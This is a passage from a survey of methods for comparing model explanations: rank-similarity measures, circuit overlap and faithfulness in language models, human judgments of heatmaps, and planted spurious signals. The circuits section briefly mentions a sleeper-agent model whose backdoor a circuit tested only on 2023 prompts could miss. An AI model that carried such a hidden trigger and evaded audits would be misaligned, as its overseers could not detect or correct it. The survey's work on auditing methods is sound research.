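A difference between two models' lists means little unless it exceeds the difference between two retrainings of the same model. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, retrained models on 100 random splits of each dataset and compared their rankings of table columns. One of their measures was average overlap, which works like RBO but weights every depth equally. The rankings were notably less stable than the predictions, and more accurate models did not have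 more stable rankings. On one DNA dataset, one method scored above 0.9 and all the others scored below 0.3.

### How the measure decides whether a text explanation is unstable

The choice of measure has a large effect on the results of studies that try to break text explanations. Most of the evidence concerns LIME, a method that deletes random words from a text, records how the model's prediction changes, and fits a simple model whose weights rank the words. An attacker replaces a few words with near-synonyms to try to change the ranking without changing the prediction. The attack succeeds if the similarity between the old and new rankings falls below a threshold.

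Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, ran this attack with nine measures and four thresholds on tweets and on patients' descriptions of their symptoms. In one description, the attack changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked". The similarity between the explanations before and after these changes was 0.72 by the Jaccard index, 0.50 by the footrule, and 0.90 by a Jaccard index that weights words by importance.

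The table shows the percentage of attacks on symptom descriptions that succeeded at each threshold.

| Measure | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 6 | 52 | 98 | 100 |
| Jaccard, weighted by importance | 0 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| Footrule | 18 | 58 | 92 | 100 |
| Footrule, weighted by importance | 4 | 28 | 60 | 94 |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 6 | 18 | 24 | 24 |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 30 |
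| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 28 |

At a threshold of 50 per cent, LIME looks very unstable by the Jaccard index but fairly robust by RBO. Lowering the threshold to 30 per cent makes LIME look stable by the Jaccard index.

Part of the disagreement arises because the same threshold requires different changes to the list under different measures. A Jaccard index of 0.5 means that a third of the words in the list are new. RBO with p = 0.5 stays at about 0.69 or higher as long as the top word stays the same, even if every other word changes, and drops to 0.5 or lower when the top word changes. The thresholds of 50 and 60 per cent therefore both test, in effect, whether the top word has changed, which explains why their success rates are identical.

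Burger and colleagues also report success rates of 95 to 100 per cent for Kendall's tau and call the measure useless for this purpose. However, their formula counts the positions where the two lists hold different items, rather than the pairs of items in reversed order. This makes their similarity the same as rank agreement, which falls sharply when one word moves to the top. Their result is a good reason to avoid rank agreement, but not evidence against the true Kendall distance.

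They recommend RBO as the best balance between sensitivity and the quality of the altered text, if the user chooses p to suit the threshold. They suggest the importance-weighted footrule when tuning p is too cumbersome or the original weights matter. They consider the plain Jaccard index too sensitive, partly because LIME's random sampling changes the list even when the text stays the same. For some datasets, this variation alone lowers similarity to around 70 per cent.

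Near-synonyms also cause false alarms. When "puked" replaces "vomit", an ordinary measure counts one word lost and another gained. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) gave partial credit based on the similarity of the two words' vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent how people use a word. This is similar to letting important pixels shift slightly in an image. With partial credit, the success rate on symptom descriptions at the 50 per cent threshold fell from 98 to 8 per cent for the Jaccard index and from 92 to 0 per cent for the footrule, but stayed at 24 per cent for RBO with p = 0.5. Most of the apparent instability under the first two measures came from counting synonyms as different words.

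Partial credit can also hide a real change, because words with similar vectors often differ in meaning. In Burger and Walter (2025), *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, one attack changed the location of a patient's rash from the knees to the hips because the two words have similar vectors. A synonym-weighted measure would probably treat them as nearly the same word.

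Burger and Walter also show that a low success rate may reflect a weak attack. They compared the usual search, which accepts the first helpful replacement, with a genetic algorithm that mutates and recombines many candidate texts. For RBO with p = 0.5 and a threshold of 30 per cent, the genetic algorithm raised the success rate on symptom descriptions from 9 to 45 per cent, though they tested only about twenty texts.

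None of these studies had an independent record of which explanations had changed, so the case for RBO is that it gives plausible results and ignores the noisy tail of the list. Ignoring the tail is sensible in a stability test, but in an audit for an unknown defect, the tail may contain the only sign that the model uses a shortcut.

### Circuits that overlap and circuits that work

Researchers also compare sets of a model's internal parts. A circuit is a set of connections that supposedly performs a particular task. In a language model, the nodes it connects are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Each connection, or edge, carries the output of one node to a later one. Researchers usually measure the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index of their nodes or edges.

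A circuit, unlike a list of words, can also be run. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) describes a test in which a researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The keys on the cabinet" but replaces the activations on every edge outside the circuit with those from a contrasting prompt, "The key on the cabinet". The circuit is faithful if the model still gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Faithfulness is (m − b′) / (b − b′), where m is the score with these replacements, b is the whole model's score on the original prompt and b′ is its score on the contrasting one. It equals 1 when the circuit fully reproduces the behaviour and 0 when it contributes nothing.

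High overlap does not guarantee high faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues used a fast approximate method to find circuits in GPT-2 small, a language model with 32,491 edges, and compared them with circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. When the task was to work out which of two people in a sentence receives a gift, the smallest circuit that included at least 90 per cent of the hand-found nodes had a faithfulness of 0. When the task was to complete ranges of years, the smallest such circuit had a faithfulness of 51 per cent. Some edges matter far more than others, and a circuit without the edge from the input to the first MLP block often fails however many other parts it gets right.

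They then ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. Node overlap had a correlation of 0.86 with faithfulness across tasks, but it was a poor guide except at the extremes, where circuits with almost no overlap predictably fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones predictably succeed. For example, the circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. No symmetric measure can represent that difference. Measuring the share of one circuit that the other contains is asymmetric, but it helped only in some cases.

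Newer work on larger models supports this conclusion. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) varied the wording, complexity or subject of four tasks and identified a separate circuit for each variant from the top 5 per cent of edges. They then tested whether each circuit worked about as well on another variant as that variant's own circuit did.

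| Does the circuit work on the other variant? | Pairs | Median edge overlap (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|
| In both directions | 43 | 0.54 |
| In one direction | 86 | 0.55 |
| In neither direction | 7 | 0.45 |

Two random sets of 5 per cent of the edges would have a Jaccard index of about 0.03, so the pairs in all three groups overlap heavily. Yet the median overlap is almost the same for pairs that work both ways and pairs that work only one way. Overlap did follow behaviour within one family of variants, where the model had to recall an item from different positions in a list. Both overlap and faithfulness declined as the positions grew further apart.

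Low overlap is just as ambiguous, because two searches of a model with the same weights can find very different circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that could do the gift task alone, with every other edge set to zero, and then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. Both circuits got every example right, but they shared only 96 of 2,351 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1 per cent. An auditor who found two such circuits before and after fine-tuning might conclude that the model had been rebuilt, even if the difference came only from the search.

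*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that different prompt templates for the same task produce systematically different circuits. Before attributing a change in a circuit to a change in the model, a researcher should therefore repeat the circuit search on the unchanged model, with the same prompts and with reworded ones.

The overlap score also depends on what counts as a part, and coarse parts can make unrelated tasks look alike. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the circuits that one method found for any two tasks in the Gemma-2 models had a component overlap of 0.62 to 1.00. At the level of single neurons, overlap was at most 0.19, except between two closely related tasks. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) likewise found much higher overlap for nodes than for edges in Gemma-3-12B, because different tasks used the same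 components but connected them differently.

Circuit size also affects the Jaccard index. *The Validation Gap* (2025) compared two circuits for detecting arithmetic errors in a small Qwen model. Their Jaccard index was 0.20, but the larger circuit contained 92 per cent of the smaller one's edges. The index was low mainly because the circuits differed in size.

Some researchers use overlap to judge the search method, because they think a good method should find similar circuits each time. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a method could get a perfect score by always returning the same circuit, whatever the task. The method it tests, CEAP, was at least as consistent as an established method but not always more faithful.

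Faithfulness in both directions is better evidence than overlap that two circuits do the same job, but a faithful circuit can still combine two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues ran a circuit search on a mix of arithmetic prompts and prompts about which object is in which box. The search returned one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes. However, the circuits for the separate tasks failed on each other's prompts, and 98 per cent of the mixed circuit's edges came from one or both of them.

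Faithfulness, like a comparison of outputs, covers only the prompts that someone supplies. If a researcher found and tested a circuit for the sleeper agent using only 2023 prompts, the circuit could be perfectly faithful on those prompts without including the edges that produce the vulnerabilities.

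## How people judge whether heatmaps agree

The human standard covers both whether people see a difference between two heatmaps and whether that difference changes their conclusion about the model. These are separate tests, because two heatmaps can look quite different and still lead to the same conclusion. Most studies with human participants apply only one of them. When Adebayo and colleagues chose their four similarity measures, they noted that quantifying human visual perception was still an open research question.

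### Which heatmap looks more similar

The most direct test used maps of where people look in a photograph, which are grids of scores, like heatmaps. In *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2018) used 400 photographs, each with a reference map from eye tracking and seven maps from programs that predict where people will look. Each question showed a photograph, its reference map and two of its predicted maps, and asked which predicted map was more like the reference. Sixteen people answered all 8,400 questions. At least ten of them gave the same answer on 79.5 per cent of the questions, whereas guessing would produce such a majority on about 45 per cent.

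Xia and colleagues then checked how often ten standard formulas picked the same map as the participants, giving more weight to questions on which people agreed. The best formula scored 72.8 per cent and the worst, a version of Kullback-Leibler divergence (which compares two probability distributions), scored 42.9 per cent. Guessing would score 50. On 50 photographs set aside for testing, ordinary correlation scored 55.9 per cent and earth mover's distance 47.9. A network trained on people's answers for 250 other photographs scored 88.8 per cent on the same 50. People's judgments of similarity are therefore regular enough for a network to learn, but the standard formulas often disagree with them.

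Participants said they looked mainly at whether the brightest and darkest areas coincided, but they also wanted the same number of bright regions, compact shapes and a clean background. Their accounts suggest what a pixel-by-pixel formula misses, since it has no term for the number of regions.

Two details of the set-up may have affected the results. First, one of the seven maps was the same central blob for every photograph. Participants usually rejected it, and the winning formula, shuffled AUC, is designed to penalise such blobs. Second, participants saw the maps with their contrast adjusted to make faint scores visible, while the formulas apparently used the unadjusted scores.

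*How Can One Choose the Best CAM-Based Explainability Method* (Costa, Moura and Alvim, 2026) used a different task and ranked the distances differently. Fifty people drew boxes around the chihuahua in each of 17 photographs, and the researchers merged the boxes into one human map per photograph. Another 50 people chose which of nine heatmaps, each made by a different method, best explained the important parts of the dog. The researchers then used each of twelve distances to rank the nine methods by how close their heatmaps were to the human map, and compared each ranking with the ranking by votes, using rank-biased overlap. L1 distance and correlation each came closest to the ranking by votes on only 6 of the 17 photographs, and earth mover's distance came closest on 5. Correlation and earth mover's distance had been close to chance in the earlier study.

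GradCAM came last with 54 of 850 votes, but that ranking may be misleading. A variant called XGradCAM, which received 55 votes, had the same distances as GradCAM on every photograph, probably because of a software bug. If the two sets of heatmaps were the same, they split the votes, and together they would have come fourth. Another limitation is that participants judged how well a heatmap fitted a dog, which is not quite the same as judging whether two heatmaps are alike.

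In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) asked 24 trained annotators to rate how much an explanation had changed after a light disturbance of the image and after a strong one. The annotators also rated whether the explanation matched how they would explain the class. The ratings covered 20 explanation methods, some of which produce heatmaps and others lists of concepts. The researchers then trained a program to predict the ratings. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings for the best version of the program, and between a single annotator's ratings and the most common rating.

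| Question | Program | Single annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Does it match how I would explain the class? | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| How much has it changed (light disturbance)? | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| How much has it changed (strong disturbance)? | 0.22 | 0.79 |

The annotators' figures are somewhat high because each annotator's own rating counts toward the most common one. Even so, people largely agreed on how much an explanation had changed. The program apparently received only one explanation at a time and couldn't compare it with another, so its failure on the last two questions is little evidence of whether a proper distance could succeed.

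How well a heatmap matches where people look is a separate quantity, and it also depends on the formula. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* reports that one network's heatmaps of chest X-rays had a Jensen-Shannon similarity close to 1 with a radiologist's gaze but a correlation close to 0. This can happen when both maps are nearly flat. For example, the four-pixel maps (0.26, 0.24, 0.26, 0.24) and (0.26, 0.26, 0.24, 0.24) are almost identical as distributions, but their small variations are uncorrelated. The study did not include human judgments of whether the maps looked alike.

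### Comparing a heatmap with the one you would have drawn

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) address what people conclude from a heatmap rather than how similar they find two heatmaps. In their theory, people first assume that the AI will answer as they would. They then imagine the heatmap they would draw to justify each possible answer, and favour the answer whose imagined heatmap is closest to the one they are shown.

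The theory takes the form of Bayes' rule. For an image x, a heatmap e and a possible answer c, the person's belief that the AI answered c is

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x),

where the sum runs over all the possible answers. P(c | x) is the belief before seeing the heatmap. The other factor, p(e | c, x), is how likely the person would be to give this heatmap as the reason for answering c. It falls off exponentially as the heatmap departs from the imagined one:

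p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − s)],

where s is the similarity between the two heatmaps and λ, the only adjustable number in the theory, sets how fast belief falls. The main version of the theory measures s by feature overlap, also called cosine similarity: Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²). This is large when both maps are bright in the same places. The rival version replaces it with L1 distance, which Yang and colleagues expected to do worse because single pixels mean little to a person.

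With two possible answers, the formula multiplies the odds of answer 1 against answer 2 by exp[λ(s₁ − s₂)]. Suppose a person is 70 per cent sure that the AI will answer "toaster" rather than "quill", and the heatmap has a similarity of 0.3 to the map the person imagines for "toaster" and 0.8 to the one they imagine for "quill". If λ is 5, the person's belief in "toaster" drops to 16 per cent.

To test this, Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs, 30 that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly and 59 that it had classified wrongly. Without seeing a heatmap, 41 people guessed which of two labels the network had chosen, and their guesses supplied the prior beliefs. Another 46 people made the same guess with a heatmap. Separate participants outlined the regions that mattered for each label, and the researchers averaged these drawings to approximate the imagined heatmaps.

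Without heatmaps, people correctly guessed the network's answer 86 per cent of the time when it was right but only 33 per cent when it was wrong, because they expected it to be right. With heatmaps, they guessed correctly 83 per cent of the time when the network was right and 47 per cent when it was wrong. The heatmap made people's guesses worse on 33 of the 89 photographs. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) had found the same pattern whether the heatmap was shown with colours or blurring. In that study, heatmaps made people less likely to expect the correct label whether or not the AI was right, so part of the benefit may be general doubt about the AI.

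The theory's predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with how often participants guessed the network's answer on each photograph. That correlation overstates the heatmap's role, because prior beliefs alone would separate the network's correct answers from most of its mistakes. Error on photographs left out of the fitting is a better test, and feature overlap reduced that mean squared error by 0.014 compared with prior beliefs alone. The L1 version's error was 0.005 higher than feature overlap's (95 per cent interval 0.001 to 0.010), so it achieved nearly two thirds of the improvement. The two versions also scaled the maps differently, which may explain some of the gap. The experiment is decent evidence that people compare heatmaps with their own expectations, but only weak evidence for feature overlap over L1.

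If the theory is roughly right, the viewer's conclusion depends on how a heatmap compares with the maps they have in mind, so no distance between two heatmaps can determine whether they lead to the same conclusion. Two heatmaps can be far apart and still have the same value of s₁ − s₂, in which case they leave the viewer with the same belief.

The theory also predicts that people will overlook the hospital tag. Someone who doesn't know about the tag would leave it blank in the map they imagine for each age class. Suppose one heatmap gives 5,000 pixels of bone a score of 1, and a second also gives the tag's 200 pixels a score of 1. The sums Σ aᵢbᵢ don't change, but √Σ aᵢ² grows by 2 per cent, so the similarity to every imagined map falls by about 2 per cent and the viewer's belief hardly changes. This fits the earlier finding that people without a warning did not conclusively reject classifiers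 that relied on spurious signals. Yang and colleagues measured whether people could tell what the network answered, which a person can do without noticing what the network relied on.

### Covering too much and covering too little

*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) studies an earlier step, how people judge whether a heatmap fits an object. Ninety people each completed 60 trials. Each trial showed one GradCAM heatmap in nine versions with different display settings, and participants selected every version they thought faithfully captured the object. A third of the participants saw colour heatmaps, a third contour lines, and a third masks that show only whether a score exceeds a threshold.

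Each heatmap fitted its object imperfectly in one of three ways. Some covered at least three quarters of the object but had at most a quarter of their highlighted area on it. Others covered at most a quarter of the object but had at least three quarters of their highlighted area on it. The rest partly overlapped the object. People accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine versions when the heatmap covered too much and 2.41 when it covered too little. The preference for over-coverage was stronger with colours and contours than with masks, probably because viewers could discount the fainter surroundings.

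Common similarity measures do not reflect this preference. Suppose an object occupies 100 pixels. One map highlights all of it plus 300 other pixels, and another highlights only 25 pixels, all on the object.

| Measure | Covers too much | Covers too little |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| L1 distance | 300 | 75 |

Two of the measures give the maps equal scores, and L1 gives a better score to the one that people tend to reject. No symmetric distance can match people's judgments, because it gives the same value when its two inputs are swapped. Suppose a small region lies inside a large one. If the large region is the heatmap and the small one is the object, the heatmap covers too much, and if they are swapped, it covers too little. People judge these two cases differently. Reporting both the share of the object that the heatmap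 covers and the share of the heatmap that lies on the object tells them apart.

Zhao and colleagues compared heatmaps with objects, so the asymmetry may not carry over fully to comparisons between two heatmaps. It seems most likely to carry over when one heatmap serves as a reference, such as the heatmap from before fine-tuning. An auditor could then miss a network that uses both the bones and the tag, because its heatmap covers the bones and something extra, and people forgive that kind of misfit.

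The display settings also changed people's judgments. In the colour version, every score below a lower limit gets the darkest colour and every score above an upper limit gets the brightest. The lower limit mattered most. In the mask and contour versions, people preferred a higher cut-off for heatmaps that covered too much, because it hides the excess. They also accepted fewer versions when the scores were spread evenly over many values than when most were either high or low, especially if the heatmap covered too much. For one polar bear photograph, one participant accepted six of the nine colour versions, while another accepted only three of the masks made from the same scores. A distance computed from the scores alone cannot predict these differences, so a study that compares a distance with human judgments should compute it from the scores as displayed to the participants.

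### Ratings, performance and metrics

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested whether the methods people like are also the ones that help them and do well on mathematical tests. They assigned each of 166 graduates in computing-related subjects to one of three methods: GradCAM, Guided Backpropagation, or LIME, which for images hides patches instead of words. In each of 12 trials, participants saw three photographs of one class with their heatmaps. They estimated how accurate the classifier was on that class, then predicted which of six more photographs it would classify correctly. Afterwards they rated their trust and satisfaction.

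| | GradCAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the heatmaps (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Best result on how many of seven metrics | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Ratings of satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. GradCAM led to significantly better accuracy estimates than both other methods, and to fewer wrong predictions than LIME. Guided Backpropagation did best on the metrics, although its heatmaps fail the randomisation checks. Neither the ratings nor the metrics would have given someone a reason to choose GradCAM, the method that helped people most.

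Kares and colleagues also tested whether better metric scores were associated with better accuracy estimates within each method. Of 21 combinations of metric and method, 12 showed a significant association, 7 of them in the unexpected direction. Two of those seven involve sparseness and may result from a reversed sign. Kares and colleagues treat a low sparseness score as meaning a concise heatmap, but under the usual definition concise heatmaps score high. If their scores follow the usual definition, that would also explain why Guided Backpropagation had both the highest sparseness and the lowest entropy.

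The stability result is harder to dismiss. Stability is measured as a distance that is supposed to be small, but with GradCAM and LIME, people estimated accuracy better when it was larger. The metric that came closest to the expected pattern was the share of the heatmap's total score that falls inside a box around the object. A larger share was associated with better estimates for two of the three methods. All these associations rest on only 12 classes, so a few unusual classes could have produced some of them.

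*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) also finds a gap between metrics and ratings, this time for counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Automatic metrics correlated only weakly and inconsistently with people's ratings, and combining several metrics often made predictions of those ratings worse. The ratings measured how good the explanations seemed, so even a metric that matched them perfectly might not identify the explanations that lead to correct beliefs.

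*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) instead tests what people conclude from heatmaps. Its 200 participants saw heatmaps with and without a correction and said which class the model was focusing on. The correction removes highlights for things absent from the image, such as a sheep in a photograph of a horse and a dog. It improved participants' accuracy, confidence and trust. This is better evidence of usefulness than a rating alone, but participants were asked only about the class, so they could correctly answer "dog" from a heatmap that also highlights a spurious signal beside the dog.

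## Testing heatmap distances on models with a planted defect

Because people often miss hidden defects, their judgments cannot establish whether a distance reflects them. Researchers can instead plant a defect during training, so they know which models are defective before they compute any distance. The main experiment of this kind is Adebayo and colleagues' study of unknown spurious signals, which is the source of the hospital tag example.

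### Planting a signal and checking that the network uses it

Adebayo and colleagues worked with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background, which is much harder to see. They trained five networks of each kind from different random starts.

A network may ignore a planted signal, and ordinary test results may not show whether it does, as Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) point out in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. Adebayo and colleagues therefore relied on the test described earlier, in which they added the signal to images and counted the switched predictions. They call the result the spurious score. For a signal c planted in class j, it is

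score = P[f(x + c) = j | f(x) ≠ j],

where f(x) is the class that the network predicts for image x, and x + c is the same image with the signal added. If a network assigns 200 untagged hands to other classes, and adding the tag switches 180 of them to pre-puberty, its score is 0.9. The cut-offs were again 0.85 for spurious networks and 0.1 for normal ones, and a normal network had to stay below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. A network with a score of 0.4 would fall into neither group, so the results cover only strong reliance.

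### Three comparisons with SSIM

Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM to compare heatmaps in three ways.

- The known-signal measure compares the defective network's heatmap for an image containing the signal with a reference that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the defective and sound networks' heatmaps for an ordinary image without the signal. A high value is bad.
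- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' heatmaps for an image containing the signal. A high value is bad. A variant compares the sound network's heatmap with the signal-only reference.

Each cell gives the average SSIM for hands, knees and dogs, in that order.

| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 / 0.51 / 0.71 | 0.66 / 0.49 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.47 / 0.79 | 0.81 / 0.76 / 0.88 |
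| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 / 0.32 / 0.42 | 0.39 / 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.39 | 0.75 / 0.66 / 0.64 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 / 0.46 / 0.59 | 0.55 / 0.47 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 0.45 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.69 / 0.73 |
| Tag, sound network against reference | 0.56 / 0.42 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.48 / 0.73 | 0.46 / 0.41 / 0.77 | 0.61 / 0.63 / 0.81 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 / 0.13 / 0.29 | 0.20 / 0.18 / 0.30 | 0.19 / 0.17 / 0.31 | 0.13 / 0.31 / 0.35 |
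| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 / 0.23 / 0.38 | 0.29 / 0.22 / 0.33 | 0.24 / 0.27 / 0.35 | 0.64 / 0.67 / 0.71 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 / 0.36 / 0.55 | 0.49 / 0.38 / 0.56 | 0.47 / 0.33 / 0.47 | 0.51 / 0.58 / 0.73 |

The cause-for-concern measure represents the situation of an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and has only untagged X-rays. If the defective network's heatmaps for those X-rays closely resemble a sound network's, they highlight the same bones, and nothing in them would lead the engineer to suspect a tag. But a low SSIM doesn't mean the engineer would notice the defect, because they have no sound network for comparison, so they couldn't tell an odd heatmap from a normal one.

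Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps do not reveal an unknown tag. The similarity values for Guided Backpropagation support this, but those for the other three methods are 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak similarity by their own rule of thumb. Taken at face value, these values mean that the two networks' heatmaps differ a lot. The values for the blur are even lower, although the heatmaps barely mark the blur even when it is present.

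The false-alarm figures are also hard to interpret. The two networks behave most differently on tagged images, yet in 11 of the 12 combinations of method and dataset, their heatmaps were more alike on tagged images than on ordinary ones. This could happen if both heatmaps highlight the tag, whether or not the network uses it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that they do, because the sound networks' similarity to the tag-only reference was above 0.4 in every case. However, the reference is blank outside the tag, and SSIM is close to 1 wherever both images are faint, so part of the similarity may come from empty background.

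Comparing both networks with the same reference reduces this problem. For hands, the defective network's similarity to the reference was 0.09 to 0.21 higher than the sound network's. For dogs, the gap was at most 0.07, and with plain gradients the sound network matched the tag-only reference better than the defective one did (0.76 against 0.71).

### What the rule of thumb rests on

The rule of thumb counts an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Adebayo and colleagues justify it by noting that unrelated images have very low SSIMs, less than 0.00023 for two images of random noise and less than 0.005 for natural images. They credit the rule to *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), which also calibrated against random noise and found an SSIM of 0.000003.

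These figures show that 0.4 is far above the similarity of two unrelated images. But two heatmaps of the same X-ray from the same explanation method are always related. As with ranked lists, the relevant baseline is the SSIM between heatmaps from two sound networks that differ only in the random start of their training. Adebayo and colleagues do not report it, although five sound networks would have given them ten such pairs for each dataset.

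*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) compared heatmaps from two copies of InceptionV3, an image classifier, trained from different random starts. The similarity of the two copies' heatmaps varied considerably between explanation methods. An SSIM of 0.35 between heatmaps from a sound and a defective network is therefore hard to interpret without the same method's SSIM for two sound networks.

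The baseline also varies with the architecture. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared networks that diagnose glaucoma from photographs of the eye, each trained on a different portion of the data. The median correlation between heatmaps was generally between 0 and 0.25 for two architectures and higher for two others, so no fixed cut-off would suit all of them.

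SSIM also depends heavily on the reference heatmap used for comparison. In the 2020 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues put every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The heatmaps from VarGrad, which measures how much gradients vary under noise, had an SSIM of 0.075 with a reference that marked the whole background evenly, but 0.98 with a reference that weighted the background by the network's own heatmap for the background alone.

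Heatmaps of pure noise can score far above zero on the cause-for-concern measure. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) got 0.996, probably because the noise was so faint that the constants in the SSIM formula dominated the result.

### The heatmap, the inputs or SSIM

A test can miss a planted defect because the heatmap doesn't contain evidence of it, the images don't trigger the defect, or the distance discards the evidence. Changing the heatmap method, the images or the distance while keeping the other two fixed can show which one caused the miss.

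Cardozo and colleagues first tested the distance itself. They drew artificial heatmaps to show what an ideal explanation method would produce in a task with two shapes, where a stripe appeared in one class. For images of that class, the defective model's heatmap marked the stripe, or the place where it would have been. The sound model's heatmap always marked the shape. On ordinary images, the two heatmaps highlighted quite different places for one of the two classes, yet the average SSIM was 0.991. The fault lies with SSIM, because the researchers had drawn the difference into the heatmaps.

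They then replaced SSIM with a classifier that predicts from one heatmap whether the model is defective. For each planted signal, they trained 100 defective and 100 sound models on computer-drawn shapes and made heatmaps with integrated gradients. They trained the classifier on heatmaps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on those from the remaining 30. On a dataset of three-dimensional shapes, it was right 98.7 to 100 per cent of the time. It did almost as well on images from other classes that contained no signal, where a person would see nothing unusual. The cause-for-concern SSIM was 0.81 to 0.85, which is high by the rule of thumb. On a dataset of flat shapes, the classifier's accuracy on signal-free images from other classes was only 59 to 69 per cent.

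The heatmaps therefore contained information that SSIM did not capture, at least in simple images. But the classifier had learned from 140 labelled models with the same planted signal, and an auditor looking for an unknown defect has no such collection. The classifier may also have detected a side effect of training on altered images instead of reliance on the signal. Testing this requires control models trained on images in which the signal appears equally often in every class.

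Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained such controls. For one group of networks, they put a translucent watermark on 80 per cent of dog photographs and 20 per cent of cat photographs. For a second group they put it on half of the photographs of each animal, and for a third on none. The first group learned to use the watermark. Its ROC-AUC (the chance that a network scores a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class.

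Clark and colleagues then measured how much importance five heatmap methods gave to the watermarked area, relative to the whole image. This area received about twice the average importance in all three groups of networks, and the most in networks that had never seen a watermark in training. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 42 to 72 per cent of the variation, while whether the network had learned to rely on the watermark or had seen it equally in both classes explained only 2 to 3 per cent.

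This is strong evidence that the heatmaps themselves cause false alarms, since the result doesn't depend on SSIM. It is still consistent with the classifier's success, because Clark and colleagues reduced each heatmap to one number and dropped the signs, while the classifier used the whole pattern. Their watermark was also a weaker clue than a tag on every image of a class, so relying on it would have helped the networks less.

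The choice of images is harder to assess. Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how much a class score depends on a user-defined concept, such as a part of the hand, and training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. Using a statistical test instead of SSIM, they found no significant difference between sound and defective networks for either kind when the signal was unknown. Several kinds of explanation therefore failed under the same condition, which suggests that images without the signal are part of the problem, although a non-significant result is weak evidence that two explanations are alike.

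A heatmap over a test image cannot highlight a patch that isn't there, so *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) instead highlights pixels in the training images that influenced a prediction. As the researchers planted a patch in more of the training images of dogs, more of the highlighted pixels fell inside it. But they measured this on pictures of ships with the same patch added, so the result doesn't show that the method would work on images without the patch.

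If the position of the signal is known, researchers can measure how much of it the explanation covers instead of using SSIM. *Attri-Net* (2024) presents a chest X-ray classifier designed to produce its own explanations. When the classifier relied on a planted tag, the top 10 per cent of pixels in its explanation covered 74.7 per cent of the tag. After the researchers guided it away from the tag, they covered 0.2 per cent.

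### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues had 200 people rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 ("definitely not" recommended for deployment) to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Defective, no warning | Defective, warning |
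|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

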